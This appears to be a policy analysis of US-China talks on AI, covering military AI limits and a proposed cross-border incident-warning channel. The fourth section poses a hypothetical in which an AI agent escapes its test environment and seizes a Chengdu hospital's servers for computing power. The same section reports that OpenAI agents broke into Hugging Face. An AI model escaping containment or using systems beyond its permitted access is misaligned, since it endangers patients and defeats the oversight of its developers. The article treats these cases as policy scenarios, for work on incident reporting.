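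Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two governments have also yet to decide which military operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar points out. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour takes part in every decision but has only 18 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

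Neither country's armed forces seem to have changed their plans. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, now titled Secretary of War, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Congress hasn't passed a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that aims to preserve human accountability in military AI, according to Frudd. China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. The looser version of Bessent's rule would allow all of this, so it would require little.

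It's also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so the governments can say they met their deadline. But by the end of the month, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of experts or published anything about the testing practices Bessent had expected them to exchange.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

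The incident channel is the most concrete promise the two governments have made, but they haven't said publicly how it will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American company escapes from its test environment and takes over the servers of a hospital in Chengdu to get more computing power. Doctors lose access to patient records, and the hospital starts turning ambulances away.

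The hospital would notice first, but it would see only an intrusion from rented American servers. It couldn't tell that an AI system was responsible or that nobody had ordered the attack. The American company might not know either, since OpenAI's staff took several days to discover that their agents had broken into Hugging Face. The first message is therefore more likely to be a question from Beijing than a warning from Washington. Bessent has spoken mainly of warnings about a country's own models, but the channel would be much more useful if each side also had to answer questions quickly.

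After the company discovers what has happened, it would still have to tell the government. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already requires the operators of computer networks to report serious cyber incidents within hours, so the hospital would probably report the incident to Beijing by morning. California law gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. If the ambulance delays harmed nobody, the company might not have to report the loss of control. Any report it did make would go to California's state government, which has no channel to Beijing.

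The reverse case is more complicated because many Chinese models are open-weight. If a criminal in a third country ran a DeepSeek model that disrupted a hospital in Ohio, DeepSeek would probably not know until the news reported it. It would make more sense to give the duty to warn to the country where the agent is running, because that country can switch off the servers.

The two governments also have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to require a warning. Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose there are 1,000 unauthorised intrusions a year and five of them do serious harm. The first rule would produce about 19 warnings a week, and officials might stop reading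 them carefully. The second would produce about one every ten weeks, but Washington wouldn't have to warn Beijing about an agent inside a hospital's network until it did serious harm.

A better rule would depend on where the agent is. Any intrusion into a hospital, power grid, bank or military network would require an immediate warning, and other incidents could go into a monthly summary. If an accident affected nuclear command systems, the warning should also go straight to both leaders, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings recommends.

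To stop the agent, the hospital needs only a few facts, such as when the intrusion began, which internet addresses the agent is using and which passwords it has stolen. It doesn't need to know how the company trained the model. The software flaw that let the agent in is harder to share, because the hospital must know about it to keep the agent out, but Chinese spies could use it against other targets. Washington could send the addresses at once and the details of the flaw a day later, after warning the software's maker. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two governments protect sensitive information.

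### An attack, a confession or an accident

Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe an American message that the intrusion was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack might say the same thing. Beijing would have more reason to believe the message if Washington reliably sent one after real accidents.

Suppose Chinese officials initially think that an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that Washington would falsely claim an accident after 10% of deliberate attacks.

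| How often Washington warns Beijing in time after a real accident | Chance that it was an accident if a warning arrives | Chance that it was an accident if no warning arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 47% |
| 80% | 89% | 18% |

A reliable channel makes warnings much more convincing, but it also makes silence more suspicious. If Washington usually warned Beijing in time and then said nothing because a company hadn't noticed its own accident, Chinese officials would think there was an 82% chance of an attack. So the channel could make a crisis worse unless companies detect their accidents quickly. It would also help if Washington could send a short message saying it didn't know the cause and was investigating.

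Actions would make a warning more credible. Chinese engineers could block the addresses that Washington sent and see whether the intrusion stopped. If the company shut the agent down at a time announced in advance, the engineers could check whether the traffic ended then. An attacker could do this too, but it would have to give up its access to the hospital.

Washington might not send a warning because doing so would mean admitting that an American company disrupted a hospital. Beijing could publish the warning, patients could use it in court, and Chinese developers could use it to win customers. The two governments could agree that a warning isn't an admission of legal responsibility and that neither will publish one without the other's consent. They probably couldn't stop patients from suing, but the agreement would give officials fewer reasons to delay a warning for legal review.

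The Cold War provides a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. An AI agreement could copy both duties, though an AI accident is harder to recognise than a missing warhead.

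A crisis channel also works only if both sides answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused. China has often withheld military contacts when angry. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News, which may show that they see the problem. Engineers who exchanged routine reports every month would probably be more likely to answer a call in a crisis than officials who had never spoken.

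### A first step or just talk

Supporters of the talks can point to slow but real progress. The two governments agreed to hold talks in 2023, affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in writing in 2024, and promised an incident channel in 2026. The last step came under a president who had shown little interest in such talks when he took office. Experts told VOA that dialogue could build confidence even without a major agreement, and Sisson said that a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. The United States and the Soviet Union also started with an easy step, setting up a hotline nine years before they limited their long-range missiles.

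Sceptics can answer that none of this is known to have delayed a training run or changed how a company tests a model. Nobody has shown that the incident channel works, three years after the leaders reportedly first discussed one. The Diplomat noted that several informal deals between the two countries fell apart in 2025 because the two sides disagreed about the terms. An unwritten understanding about "major" military actions could easily fail for the same reason. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

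The sceptics are right that both governments are willing to talk about accidents but neither has accepted a rule that would slow it down or weaken its military. It's still too early to conclude that the talks have failed, because the September commitment is only two months old and nobody has publicly reported an accident that tested it. The governments could show that they mean it before an accident happens, by taking steps that wouldn't change who is ahead. Washington could give Beijing a technical report on last summer's OpenAI intrusions, and Beijing could add loss of control to the tests its companies already have to pass.

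Trump and Xi may soon have another chance to fill in the details. The G20 summit will be held on 14 and 15 December at Trump's resort in Doral, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The State Department said on 12 November that Xi would attend, but Beijing hadn't confirmed this by 20 November, according to Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*. If he attends, it will be the leaders' fourth meeting of the year. They could at least announce which office in each capital will answer the incident channel and when the first drill will take place.
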